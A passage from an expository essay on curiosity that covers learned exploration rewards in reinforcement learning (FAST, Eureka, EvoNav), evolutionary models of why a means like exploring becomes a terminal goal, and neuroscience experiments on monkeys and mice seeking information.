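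Their method starts with a hint from the designer, such as a bonus for reaching a halfway point, and learns how much weight to give it in each state. The outer objective also includes a penalty on γ, the discount factor the agent uses while learning. This favours rewards that indicate good actions immediately, so they work even if the agent is short-sighted.

In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps, the researchers tried a hint that rewarded the actions of a very bad policy. Agents that added this hint to the objective reward lasted 9 steps, while those with the bilevel method lasted 475 on average. With a good hint, simple addition did slightly better than the bilevel method, at 499 steps against 487. In a grid world with a misleading bonus at the centre, the bilevel method learned to penalise the agent for going there.

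This protects against bad hints, but the method is less suited to finding rewards for curiosity. The outer objective measures how good the final policy is and does not directly count what the agent earns while learning. An exploration bonus that helped the agent reach the same policy in half the time would therefore improve the objective little, except through the penalty on γ. The gradient also describes small changes to the final policy, whereas the main benefit of exploring is often discovering a completely different one.

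### Searching for curiosity programs

A neural network trained in one grid world is hard to reuse in another where the observations have a different form, but a short program can be more portable. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for programs that generate an internal reward while the agent learns. Unlike the reward programs Niekum had evolved, which used only the current state, these could learn and store information.

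Each program combined up to seven operations and could use the current state, the action and the next state as inputs. Its building blocks included neural networks, stores of past observations and measures of distance. The programming language adapted each network to its inputs, so the same program could run on images or on a robot's joint angles.

This language can express several known exploration bonuses, including *random network distillation*, which uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to copy the first network's output for each state the agent visits. The reward is the difference between their outputs. It is large in a new state and shrinks with repeated visits as the second network learns to match the first.

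After removing duplicates and programs that could not work, the researchers had about 52,000 candidates. They tried half of them, using each program's operations to predict which would do well, and stopped unpromising runs early. The search took 13 GPU-days, whereas testing every program in the hardest environments would have taken decades.

The best program, which they named FAST, has only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the resulting state, applies the network to the states before and after each action, and gives a reward when the two predictions differ. Since the network learns to imitate the agent's behaviour, FAST rewards moving between states in which the agent tends to act differently. Of the top 16 programs, 13 were versions of FAST. The other three used a more complicated method that the researchers found hard to understand. As far as they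 knew, nobody had proposed either method before.

A second search, in a game about landing a spacecraft, looked for the best way to combine this internal reward i with the objective reward r. The winner, out of 2,500 candidates, was

reward = [ (1 + i − t/T) i + (t/T) r ] / (1 + i)

where t is the agent's age and T is the length of its life. At the start, the reward is exactly i, so the agent ignores the task and explores. As it gets older, the objective reward gradually takes over. This resembles a childhood of play followed by an adulthood of work, although the agent has to know how long it will live.

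The programs did well in worlds quite unlike the image-based grid where the search took place. Of the programs that were clearly good in the grid, more than 90 per cent also did well in the landing game and the acrobot task. The researchers then ran the top 16 on two simulated robots, with these average scores:

| Internal reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
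| Programs from the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published curiosity methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The ranges are one-standard-deviation intervals, and each program ran only twice per robot. The search clearly beat the crude rewards and roughly matched the methods that researchers had designed. It outperformed those methods in the original grid and the acrobot task.

However, the first search is weak evidence about where curiosity comes from. It scored programs by how many different squares the agent visited, so exploration was already the objective. Alet and colleagues chose this score to keep the search fast, and later tests confirmed that the programs also help with other objectives. But the search does not show that selection for food or points would produce curiosity. The schedule for combining rewards is better evidence, because the second search scored it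 by success at landing, and the formula selected still began with exploration alone.

FAST is also an odd kind of curiosity because, unlike random network distillation, it has no built-in mechanism that makes the reward fade as a state becomes familiar. An agent could in principle keep collecting the reward by moving back and forth between two states where it usually takes different actions.

### Reward functions written by language models

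Alet's search had to assemble programs with little information about their meaning. A language model can immediately generate a plausible reward function from a task description. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 in this way and adopted Singh and colleagues' definition of the optimal reward problem.

Eureka gives a language model a description of the task and the code that defines the robot's surroundings, and the model writes 16 reward functions. A reinforcement learner trains with each one that runs. The model is then given the code of the best one, its fitness score and a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training. It uses these to write 16 new versions. In one task, where a robot hand turns an object, the model adjusted a constant, rewrote the term for the distance between fingers and object, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.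 Five rounds from each of five starting points give up to 400 reward functions per task.

Eureka, which uses GPT-4 to write rewards, beat human experts' rewards on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. The researchers kept the learner's existing settings, which already suited the human rewards, so the settings put Eureka at a disadvantage. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the approach could probably achieve more today.

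Most of the computation goes into training a new policy to test each reward. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, reduced this computation for a robot moving through a crowd by testing rewards in three stages. The first stage trains no policy. It uses simple rules to rank recorded journeys by success, progress and collisions, and a candidate reward scores well if it ranks them in a similar order. The second stage trains small policies for a short time, and only the third trains full ones. The later stages are still necessary because a reward that ranks recorded journeys correctly could mislead a robot that discovers new behaviour.

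In the harder of two tests, where the people in the crowd varied more, the robot reached its goal 93.2 per cent of the time with EvoNav's reward. The success rate was 91.4 per cent with CARD, another method based on language models, and 86.7 per cent with Eureka. It was 89.4 per cent with CrowdNav++, an existing method with a hand-written reward.

Eureka and EvoNav produced task-specific rewards, such as a bonus for approaching a goal or a penalty for a collision, rather than curiosity. This is largely a result of how the researchers set up the problem. Eureka's reward functions use the current state and action, and EvoNav's use only the current state, so neither has a record of what the agent has tried. A language model could easily write a novelty bonus if the reward function had access to such a record, but these experiments did not test whether the search would then select one.

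The gradient methods described here remain limited to grid worlds, games and standard simulated robots, although other researchers have extended the idea to learning the whole learning rule. Eureka and EvoNav do not calculate gradients through the learning process, so they can work with any learner and produce a reward that a person can read, but they require complete training runs.

### When the objective is wrong

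All these methods judge a reward by the objective, so they cannot detect a mistake in the objective itself. Gupta's group tested a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, with an objective that rewarded moving forward and a hint that penalized using too much force at the joints. When they made the penalty four times as large, agents that simply added it to the objective reward failed to learn, while the bilevel method succeeded. This is the right result if only forward movement matters. But if the designer also wanted to protect the joints, the method could disregard the penalty, because the objective did not include joint protection.

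EvoNav's results show a similar trade-off. Its robot reached the goal more often and had fewer collisions than the one with the hand-written reward, but it intruded more on people's space, scoring 7.7 against 4.2 on a measure where lower is better. In the easier test, the gap was larger, at 8.9 against 3.1. The rules in the first stage of the search ranked journeys by success, progress and collisions, but not by whether the robot kept out of people's way. This isn't clear evidence that the reward exploited a flaw in the objective, since the later stages used more measures and the rewards from Eureka and CARD had similar intrusion scores. But a more thorough search would not fix the problem unless someone first decided how much discomfort to the people nearby was acceptable for a little extra success.

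## The argument that evolution installed a means as an end

Sorg's bird explored because its reward favoured moves it had neglected, but the search selected that reward because it led to worms. Animal curiosity may have arisen in the same way. If so, an animal can want to find things out for its own sake, and it has this desire because ancestors that found things out left more descendants.

### Two senses of "instrumental"

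An agent pursues a *terminal goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it expects that goal to serve another one. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives opening a car door as an example of an instrumental goal, since people do it to drive somewhere. A goal can be both, as when someone who needs dinner also enjoys cooking.

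Biologists draw a different distinction, between the proximate and ultimate causes of a behaviour. The *proximate cause* is the mechanism in the animal that produces the behaviour. The *ultimate cause* is the advantage that led natural selection to preserve that mechanism. For example, the proximate cause of a songbird's singing in spring is that longer days change its hormones. The ultimate cause is that singing helped its ancestors attract mates, though the bird need not know anything about offspring to sing.

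"Curiosity is instrumental" can mean that an animal explores because it expects to gain something, or that curiosity evolved because exploring was useful. The second claim could be true whatever the animal itself wants. On the view that evolution installed a means as an end, exploring evolved because it was useful, but the animal explores for the sake of exploring. Natural selection has no goals, so "evolution's reason" is a figure of speech.

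Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why people value food for its own sake rather than only as a means to having offspring. They point to the demographic transition, in which incomes rose but people had fewer children. People who wanted food and comfort only for the sake of offspring would presumably have spent the extra income on a larger family. This suggests that people value many things for reasons other than reproduction, though it isn't conclusive, because parents with fewer children can give each a better start.

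Yudkowsky had already stated the general view in essays from 2007. He argued in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* that an organism carries out its inherited adaptations and does not aim at fitness itself. On this view, people's terminal values are largely things that tended to go along with reproduction in the past, such as curiosity.

### What a piece of information is worth

An agent that cared only about descendants could still explore, provided it could work out when exploring was worthwhile. To do this, it would need to calculate the value of information:

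VOI = 𝔼ₓ[ max 𝔼(U | a, x) ] − max 𝔼(U | a)

U is the outcome the agent cares about, x is what it might learn, and both maxima are over its possible actions a. The first term is the average result if the agent learns x and then picks the best action. The second is the result of the action that looks best without knowing x.

In the slot machine example with ten pulls, arm A pays 0.6 and arm B is equally likely to pay 1 every time or 0 every time. After one pull of arm B, nine pulls remain. If the gambler has learned what arm B pays, it collects 9 by staying with a good arm B or 5.4 by switching to arm A, an average of 7.2. Without that knowledge it would play arm A and collect 5.4, so the information is worth 1.8. The pull of arm B itself yields 0.1 less on average than a pull of arm A, because arm B's average payoff is 0.5. Trying arm B therefore has a net gain of 1.7, raising the gambler's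 average total from 6.0 to 7.7.

Information that cannot change a choice is worth nothing. If arm B paid either 0.5 or 0.1, the gambler would stay with arm A whatever it learned about arm B. Learning about arm B on the last pull is also worthless, because the gambler has no choices left to make.

This calculation is easy because the gambler faces one unknown and knows the odds and how many pulls remain. With more arms like arm B, each arm can be untried, good or bad, so n arms give 3ⁿ states of knowledge. Ten arms give 59,049 and thirty give more than 200 trillion. Mathematicians have found shortcuts for some problems with independent arms, but an animal's unknowns are usually connected. A snake in one thicket makes a snake in the next more likely. The animal would also need odds for things it has never met, and some idea of which decisions the information might affect. A young rat that learns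 a side passage today may not need it until a predator blocks the main one months later.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument that evolution would build in a reward for finding things out has four premises:

1. Information often raised the fitness of an animal's ancestors by more than it cost them to get.
2. Those ancestors could not work out what each piece of information was worth.
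3. Natural selection could give them a built-in reward for the usual signs of useful information, such as novelty.
4. Such a reward makes an animal explore even if it has no belief about what it will gain.

If all four are true, selection should favour animals that treat finding things out as a terminal goal.

Nobody seriously disputes that information was useful, but that alone doesn't show that evolution would have made exploring rewarding in itself. An animal that already explored as much as it should would gain nothing from an extra reward. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, make this point about courtship, which needs no reward of its own if an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that animals would have explored too little without the reward. This is harder to establish, but it is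 plausible because the downsides of exploring are immediate while many of its benefits come much later.

Some animals are good at judging when to explore. Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) describes a 1978 experiment in which Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor let great tits choose between two options that yielded food with unknown probabilities. The birds gave up some food early on to learn which option was better, and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. This counts against any version of the argument in which animals are hopeless at such problems. But the birds need not have calculated the value of information, because a simple rule, such as a built-in taste for sampling, can come close to the best strategy. Choosing between two options is also much simpler than deciding whether to investigate an unfamiliar noise.

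The reward has to respond to something the animal can detect. *If Anyone Builds It* gives three examples. A strange squawking from the bathroom makes a person very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, and finding their hand still attached to their wrist in the morning doesn't make them curious at all. None of these reactions requires an estimate of what the person might learn. Ancestors who ignored strange noises nearby presumably left few descendants.

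Selection could have given animals better beliefs instead of a new reward, but Samuelson and Swinkels reply that mutations can adjust a taste far more easily than they can build in knowledge. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others, selection will favour whichever animals make the better choices, however complicated the effects of carrots on health. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take trial and error over vastly more possibilities. Larger brains would help animals work things out for themselves, but they use a lot of energy and, in humans, make childbirth more dangerous.

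Selection could also have produced exploration as a reflex. Rayo and Robson consider an animal with a fixed response to every circumstance and doubt that it would do as well as one that draws conclusions from what it observes, though they call this argument speculative. The argument is stronger for exploration than for most behaviour, because which move is exploratory depends on where the animal has already been, so the animal would need a separate reflex for every possible past. Still, a bacterium that changes direction at random explores without any reward, so the argument applies only to animals that learn from reward.

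The fourth premise implies that clever animals may explore too much, because a reward for exploring that works without any belief about its use also works on an animal that does foresee the use. For example, if only one pull remained, a bonus for trying arm B could mislead even a gambler who plans ahead. Humans plan further ahead than other animals and do not seem less curious, although one might expect the built-in reward to be weakest in the animals that plan best. This may be because humans can also do more with what they learn, and their ability to foresee the uses of information may have grown more slowly than the number of uses.

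### A formal model

Samuelson and Swinkels turned this reasoning into a model with a single decision. An agent accepts or rejects an option, such as a risky meal. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it rejects the option, it does so with probability q. The agent receives an imperfect signal about each probability, s_p and s_q, and uses a rule φ (phi) to turn each signal into an estimate. It gets a utility of 1 from success and an additional utility y from the act of accepting. It therefore accepts if

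y + φ(s_p) > φ(s_q)

Let δ (delta) be φ(s_p) − φ(s_q), the advantage the agent believes accepting has, and let Δ be p − q, the advantage it really has. The agent accepts when δ is greater than −y, but accepting is the better choice when Δ is greater than 0. Over many generations, selection should favour the y that brings the most success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this y satisfies

𝔼[ Δ | δ = −y ] = 0

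In words, accepting and rejecting must be equally good, on average, in the cases where the agent cannot decide between them. If accepting were better in those cases, a slightly larger y would make the agent accept in more of them and raise its chance of success. The proof assumes that the average true advantage of accepting never falls as the agent's estimate of it rises.

An agent that reads its signals correctly is undecided exactly when the two choices are equally good, so the best y is 0. So an agent with a full prior understanding of how the world works does best if it cares only about reproductive success. An agent with an imperfect understanding will nearly always do better if the act itself also brings some utility.

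One of the paper's examples shows how much this can matter. Suppose p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent sees it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the agent sees a random number between 0 and 1 and treats it as q. If y, the utility for accepting, is 0, the agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With the best y, which is 1/3, it succeeds about 52.5 per cent of the time. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time, so the utility for accepting recovers a little under half of the loss from not knowing q.

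Samuelson and Swinkels mostly discuss food and sex, and their agent never learns anything it could use later. Their model can still describe curiosity if the option is to investigate something strange and p includes every later benefit of what the agent discovers. The animal in the example is then too optimistic about leaving strange things alone. A built-in liking for investigating them partly corrects this mistake, though the animal never learns that it was mistaken.

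The size of this liking need not match how useful investigating is on average. Suppose that when the animal estimates the advantage of investigating as δ, the true advantage is 0.1 + 0.5δ. An animal that typically estimates 0.4 is too optimistic, because the true advantage is then 0.3. Yet the best y is 0.2, which pushes the animal further towards investigating, because y only matters in close cases, and the true advantage is 0 when the animal's estimate is −0.2. If its estimates were less informative, so that the true advantage was 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y would rise to 1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people cannot stop themselves blinking for more than a few seconds. A person is unlikely ever to have good evidence that not blinking is wise, so the urge overrides almost any belief.

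The result depends on the agent using the same rule φ for every signal. Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that the problem would be trivial if the agent could process each kind of signal correctly, because utility for success alone would be enough. No real animal uses a single rule for everything, but the model only requires that an animal have few ways of forming beliefs compared with the number of situations it meets, which seems a safe assumption. It is less clear whether the remaining errors would usually make animals explore too little. In another of the paper's examples, the agent's estimates are correct on average for both choices, and the best y is negative.

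### Three related models

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different limitation, that an individual has very few offspring to learn from. In his model, an individual chooses repeatedly between two arms that yield unknown amounts of food, and more food means more offspring on average. Judging the arms by counting births would be a mistake. Suppose the food from one arm gives a 30 per cent chance of a birth each year, the food from the other gives 20 per cent, and an individual tries each arm for five years. The better arm will have produced more births only about half the time. The worse arm will be ahead in 23 per cent of cases, and the two will be level in the rest.

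An individual that finds food itself rewarding can compare the arms after every meal. Robson proves that, with the right utility for food, a simple rule of thumb adapts quickly to any pair of arms and needs no beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, he proves that any rule optimal for every pair of arms must act as if it used this utility. Births would be an even worse guide to the value of exploring, since exploring usually affects them through food or safety. However, Robson's individual receives no reward for trying an unfamiliar arm, because the rule of thumb handles exploration. His result explains why a means such as food can become an end, but it doesn't show that exploring must become one too.

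Rayo and Robson divide the relevant information between natural selection and the individual. Over many generations, selection can shape utility to fit facts that stay the same, such as the benefits of fatty food. The individual observes local facts, such as where the food is today. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain conditions, adding a suitable utility for actions to the utility for offspring makes the individual choose as well as if it had both kinds of information. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, by contrast, the best utility usually leaves some mistakes uncorrected. For exploration, the lasting fact would be that unfamiliar places often contain something useful, and the local fact would be which places are unfamiliar to a particular animal.

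Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, consider how a built-in reward should change during life. In a 2005 draft of the article, they assume that a brain can produce only a limited range of happiness and cannot tell apart options whose expected happiness is nearly the same. The range is therefore best concentrated where it separates good choices from slightly worse ones. In the simplest case, happiness is all or nothing and depends on whether a result is better than expected. Someone who expects to gather ten pieces of fruit is happy with eleven and unhappy with nine. If a run of good seasons raises the expectation to twenty, eleven pieces bring no happiness.

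This may help explain why satisfaction with a discovery fades. But in Rayo and Becker's model, the reward depends only on results and the individual chooses how to get them, so the model does not predict a reward for exploring itself.

### When curiosity misfires

If evolution built in a reward for the signs of useful information, the reward should continue when those signs no longer indicate anything useful. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of students who find the mathematics of lightning dull, although it has far more practical value than a story about Thor's anger. Human curiosity is much older than physics, and selection has had too little time to adjust it. The example is suggestive, but students might find the mathematics dull because it is hard work, even if they wanted to know the answer.

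Curiosity should also cause mistakes in the environment where it evolved. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example with the random signal, an agent with no utility for accepting wrongly accepts 5.6 per cent of the time and wrongly rejects 22.2 per cent of the time. The best built-in utility for accepting triples wrong acceptances to 16.7 per cent, but reduces wrong rejections by more, to 5.6 per cent. An animal that wastes time on a useless novelty may likewise be making a mistake caused by a reward that benefits it overall. Some animals even give up food for information they cannot use.

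The reward should also be hard to change with new information. Samuelson and Swinkels illustrate this with fear, which discourages exploring. Many people remain afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless, but few are afraid of mushrooms, although both can be deadly. Suppose each trip into a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and no other sign of danger. A person who makes 1,000 trips has about a 63 per cent chance of dying. Now suppose a poisonous mushroom kills 2 people in 1,000 and makes everyone else ill. Eating one is riskier than one trip into the swamp, but the survivors learn to avoid the mushrooms, so their total risk stays at 0.2 per cent. Selection should therefore produce the strongest fear of dangers that kill without warning, and leave people freer to experiment where they can survive their mistakes.

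Whether an object is present may matter too. People find cashews in a bowl harder to resist than cashews in the pantry, and Samuelson and Swinkels explain this by adding a utility penalty for passing up an option that is in front of them. Such a penalty is useful if people judge distant options, such as whether to go hunting, more reliably than immediate ones, such as whether to eat. If the same holds for curiosity, an unopened box on the table should tempt people more than an equally mysterious box they have only heard about, and leaving it closed should feel worse than never having seen it.

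### Can anyone test the account?

Critics often complain that evolutionary explanations are "just-so stories" that fit whatever behaviour is already known. Robson recognised this danger and hoped that general and complete models would be less open to the charge. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) examined Robson's scenarios and argued that they overlook ideas and distinctions from other evolutionary work that would lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

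Samuelson and Swinkels's model shows why the complaint is hard to dismiss. The best utility for an act can be positive, negative or zero, depending on how the true probabilities varied and how the agent misread them. Better information usually calls for a smaller correction, but they give an example in which the agent needs a correction where its information is good and not where it is poor. Nobody can measure these quantities for animals that lived a million years ago, so a theorist who observes strong curiosity can choose an ancestral environment that would have favoured it, and could have done the same had curiosity been weak.

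Misfiring is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an interest in novelty would persist where it was useless even if it were merely a side effect of the way brains learn. The two explanations differ on which signs should attract an animal. If selection shaped the reward, animals should be drawn most to the signs that used to accompany useful information, and less to others that are just as noticeable. The explanation of snakes and mushrooms can be checked in a similar way. It predicts that people and animals will have more built-in fear of dangers that kill without warning than of equally deadly ones that make their victims ill first. Samuelson and Swinkels knew about the fear of snakes before they explained it, but the same reasoning applies to dangers they did not consider.

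Simulations can test this reasoning, and their results could have counted against it. In Zheng and co-workers' Empty Rooms, the search produced a reward for visiting new places, but in Sorg's dark-room world it produced a penalty for approaching what the bird could not predict. So selection for an outside objective does not always produce curiosity; it depends on whether exploring helps that particular agent. These results support the claim that selection *can* turn a means into an end, but they cannot show that monkeys or people became curious this way.

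Comparisons between living species would be better evidence about that history. Closely related animals should differ in curiosity according to how often unfamiliar things help or harm them. To test this, researchers would have to estimate those frequencies before measuring curiosity. Otherwise, they could explain any incurious species by saying that its ancestors had little to gain from exploring.

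## The case for curiosity as a drive in its own right

If evolution made curiosity rewarding in itself because it was useful, an animal can be curious without expecting to gain anything by it. Researchers who call curiosity a drive in its own right sometimes mean only this, but sometimes they are making a stronger claim.

The most modest claim is that curiosity is unlearned, so an animal wants to find things out before it has learned that this leads to food or safety. Harlow and Berlyne both defended versions of this claim. Another claim is that curiosity has its own brain circuits, separate from those that make animals seek food and other rewards. Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal mechanisms of novelty seeking*, argue this for one form of curiosity, the desire to see new things. The boldest claim is that information is a separate objective, which even an ideal theory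 should not reduce to expected reward. Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, propose a theory of this kind.

### Choosing information that has no use

An animal that wanted information only for its use would not care about information that comes too late to affect any choice. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, tested this with two rhesus monkeys. On each trial, a monkey looked at one of two coloured targets and a few seconds later received either a large drink of water (about 1 ml) or a tiny one (0.04 ml). The two drinks were equally likely whichever target it chose. After one colour, a symbol appeared whose shape showed which drink was coming. After the other colour, the same symbols appeared at random, regardless of which drink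 was coming.

The value of information was zero, because the monkeys had no choice left to make when the symbol appeared. Yet after a few days of training, one chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other nearly always chose it.

Perhaps the warning let the monkeys get their mouths ready and enjoy the water more. To test this, the researchers ended every trial of a second task with an informative symbol that lasted 1.5 seconds, long enough to prepare for the drink. The monkey's choice now determined only whether it found out immediately or about two seconds later. Both monkeys still chose to find out immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, both switched to the newly informative one.

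A standard reinforcement learner would have no preference between the informative and random symbols. For one monkey, the drinks were 0.88 ml and 0.04 ml, so a random symbol predicts 0.46 ml on average. An informative symbol predicts 0.88 ml half the time and 0.04 ml the other half, which also averages 0.46 ml. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka add that a popular learning method, TD(λ), would even avoid the advance information.

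They suggest that information has intrinsic value to the monkeys because it generally helps learning, and they compare this with the intrinsically motivated learning programs of Barto, Singh and Chentanez. Animals learn faster when a cue shows them early how well an action has worked, and an animal that never sought such cues would have little to learn from. They therefore see the preference as having an evolutionary use, rather than as a fault, even though the information had no use in the experiment.

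The monkeys in these tasks gave up nothing for the information, so even a very slight preference could have made them choose it almost every time. A better measure is how much reward an animal will give up for information. Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, found that monkeys reliably gave up water to learn the result of a gamble in advance. Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023), in *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, found that mice trained on an odour task also gave up water for information that did not change their reward. Since both rodents and primates will give up water for information, the preference is unlikely to be a quirk of two highly trained monkeys.

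These experiments are weaker evidence that curiosity is unlearned. An adult monkey has spent years learning that some sights predict food, and it may have come to like such sights in general. The task also keeps renewing any learned liking, because one of the informative symbols always comes before a large drink. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka mention an older theory in which the good-news symbol becomes a strong secondary reward that outweighs the disappointment of the bad-news symbol. The monkey would then like the informative colour because it sometimes leads to good news. So the best evidence that curiosity is unlearned is still the behaviour of infants and of monkeys who solve puzzles for no reward. The useless-information test supports the claim that animals want information beyond its immediate use.

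### The pleasure of looking forward

People may enjoy looking forward to a holiday for weeks. If monkeys similarly enjoy looking forward to a large drink, they have a reason other than curiosity to find out early that one is coming. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka list such anticipatory emotions among the possible explanations of their result.

*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* develops this idea into a model in which surprise intensifies the pleasure of waiting. Suppose the pleasure is proportional to the water the monkey expects, and a surprise multiplies it by 1.5. After a random symbol, the monkey expects 0.46 ml and is not surprised, so its pleasure is 0.46. After an informative symbol, its pleasure is 1.5 × 0.88 = 1.32 if the symbol signals a large drink and 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06 if it signals a tiny one, which averages 0.69. The informative colour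 is now better because surprise adds much more pleasure when the monkey expects a large drink than when it expects a tiny one.

The model reproduces monkeys' choices in a later experiment with three targets. Informative symbols always followed one target, followed another half the time and never followed the third. The monkeys preferred the targets in that order, as would a monkey that wanted information for its own sake.

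Bad news is a better test of the two explanations. An animal that seeks information for the pleasure of anticipation has no reason to learn about a coming misfortune, and may avoid learning about it out of dread. Yet rats prefer electric shocks that follow a warning signal to shocks without one, though this might be because a warned rat can brace itself. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also cite a 1997 study of people by Lieberman and three co-workers, which found, according to its title, that bad news is sometimes better than no news.

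Curiosity about what might have been is even harder to explain by anticipation. Wang and Hayden reported in 2019 that monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes, the results they would have had if they had chosen differently. A monkey cannot look forward to a drink it has already missed. Anticipation may therefore explain part of the demand for advance information about rewards, but probably not all of it.

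### Does the brain value information and reward together?

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when an animal's prospects are better than it expected and less when they are worse. Many neuroscientists think that animals use this signal to learn which actions to repeat. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 of these neurons in their two monkeys and found that the neurons also responded to the prospect of information. They fired more when the informative target appeared than when the random one did, although the monkeys could expect the same amount of water from both.

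The effect was moderate. A typical neuron fired more on the informative trial in about 60 per cent of pairings between an informative trial and a random one. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information and, in the other monkey, on days when it chose information more often. The researchers had selected these neurons because they responded to water, so the result shows that neurons that signal water can also signal information, but not how many dopamine neurons do so.

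Brain scans of people suggest something similar. In 2019, Kobayashi and Hsu scanned people who could pay to learn more about a lottery, and reported a common neural code for the value of reward and the value of information.

The orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that helps animals evaluate their options, seems to work differently. In a study by Blanchard and colleagues, monkeys combined the values of water and information when they chose, but neurons in this region had no consistent tendency to do so. How a neuron responded to more water did not predict how it responded to an offer of information.

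The orbitofrontal cortex may code many attributes of an option separately, not just information. If so, its separate coding of information is weak evidence of separate machinery for curiosity. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) gave monkeys options with several attributes, showed each attribute as a separate cue and tracked the monkeys' eyes. Neurons in the region encoded the value of the attribute the monkey was attending to, whatever the option's other attributes were.

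Monkeys trade water and information for each other, so their brains must compare the two values somewhere. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that specialised areas might work out the value of information and pass it to the dopamine neurons, which would signal both values on one scale. Curiosity would then have its own machinery for working out value but share the dopamine signal with hunger and thirst. Information could still be a primary reward rather than a learned one, because food and water are both primary rewards and share that signal.

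### The zona incerta and the search for novelty

The strongest evidence for separate machinery concerns novelty. Ogasawara and colleagues showed monkeys familiar pictures that changed when the monkeys looked at them. Some always changed into a picture the monkey had never seen, and others into another familiar picture. The monkeys got the same juice either way, and nothing they saw could help them get more later. All four monkeys were quicker to look at the pictures that led to something new, and preferred them when given a choice.

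The researchers then recorded neurons in the zona incerta, a small region beneath the thalamus. Many of these neurons became more active just before the monkey looked at a picture that would bring something new. Dopamine neurons responded strongly to unexpected juice, but on average they responded no differently to novelty. The same was true of the lateral habenula, a structure that inhibits dopamine neurons.

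Recordings alone cannot show that the zona incerta causes monkeys to seek novelty, so the researchers used a drug to silence part of it on one side of the brain. The monkeys' bias towards novelty weakened, but only for pictures on the opposite side of their view. This is good evidence of a specific effect, because a tired or distracted monkey would have lost interest on both sides. The researchers also searched 17 other brain regions and found the clearest predictions of novelty in a part of the temporal cortex that deals with object memory. Its signals came earlier than those in the zona incerta, and nerve fibres connect the two.

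They also recorded the zona incerta while monkeys chose advance information about rewards. That task activates dopamine neurons, but it did not activate the zona incerta the way the novelty task did. So a monkey's desire to see new things and its desire to know about an upcoming reward seem to depend on different circuits. "Curiosity" may refer to several drives, in which case a result about one need not apply to the others.

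Novelty seeking is probably less separate from reward than it first appears. Ogasawara and colleagues point out that dopamine neurons respond to new objects whose reward value the monkey has yet to learn. The published version of their study, *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* (2022), is also more cautious, and rules out a role only for "many dopamine neurons" in the area where they recorded.

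Experiments on mice also connect the zona incerta with curiosity. Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues (2021), in *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior*, found that inhibitory neurons in its middle part are essential for a mouse's decision to investigate an object or another mouse. These neurons belong to a pathway that runs from the prefrontal cortex to the midbrain. According to the review *Seeking motivation and reward*, activating the pathway increased intensive investigation and deactivating it had the opposite effect, but neither changed more casual investigation. Sharma, Badenhorst and colleagues (2024), in *Inhibitory medial zona incerta pathway drives exploratory behavior*, found that another pathway from the same area promotes exploration through a region that controls walking and running.

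However, the zona incerta does more than support curiosity. Stimulating its inhibitory neurons can make mice binge on food, and some of these neurons help mice catch prey, as *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* describes. Korobkova and Dias (2026), in *Demonstrating the ability of GABAergic cells in the zona incerta*, found that such neurons also affect how hard mice will work towards a goal. In *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior*, the neurons signalled almost any kind of movement, whether the mouse was exploring or doing a learned task. The region may contain distinct groups of neurons for these functions, or it may help turn many kinds of motivation into action. In the second case, the circuitry specific to novelty would lie mainly in the temporal cortex.

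### Two objectives in competition

Even if curiosity is unlearned and has separate circuits, an animal still has to determine how much to explore. The usual answer is the amount that maximizes its long-run reward, but this can rarely be calculated. Peterson and Verstynen argue that the problem is so hard only because theorists assume that exploring and exploiting serve the same objective. They propose that an animal explores purely to learn and exploits purely for reward, and that the two motives compete for control of its behaviour.

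Their theory needs a measure of information that does not depend on reward. They treat an animal's memory as a list of numbers, such as the strengths of its synapses, and base the value E of an observation on how much that list changes. E must meet four conditions:

1. It changes smoothly as the change in memory grows or shrinks.
2. It is lowest when every part of memory changes by the same amount, because such a change teaches the animal nothing specific.
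3. It is never negative, even if what the animal learns later does it harm.
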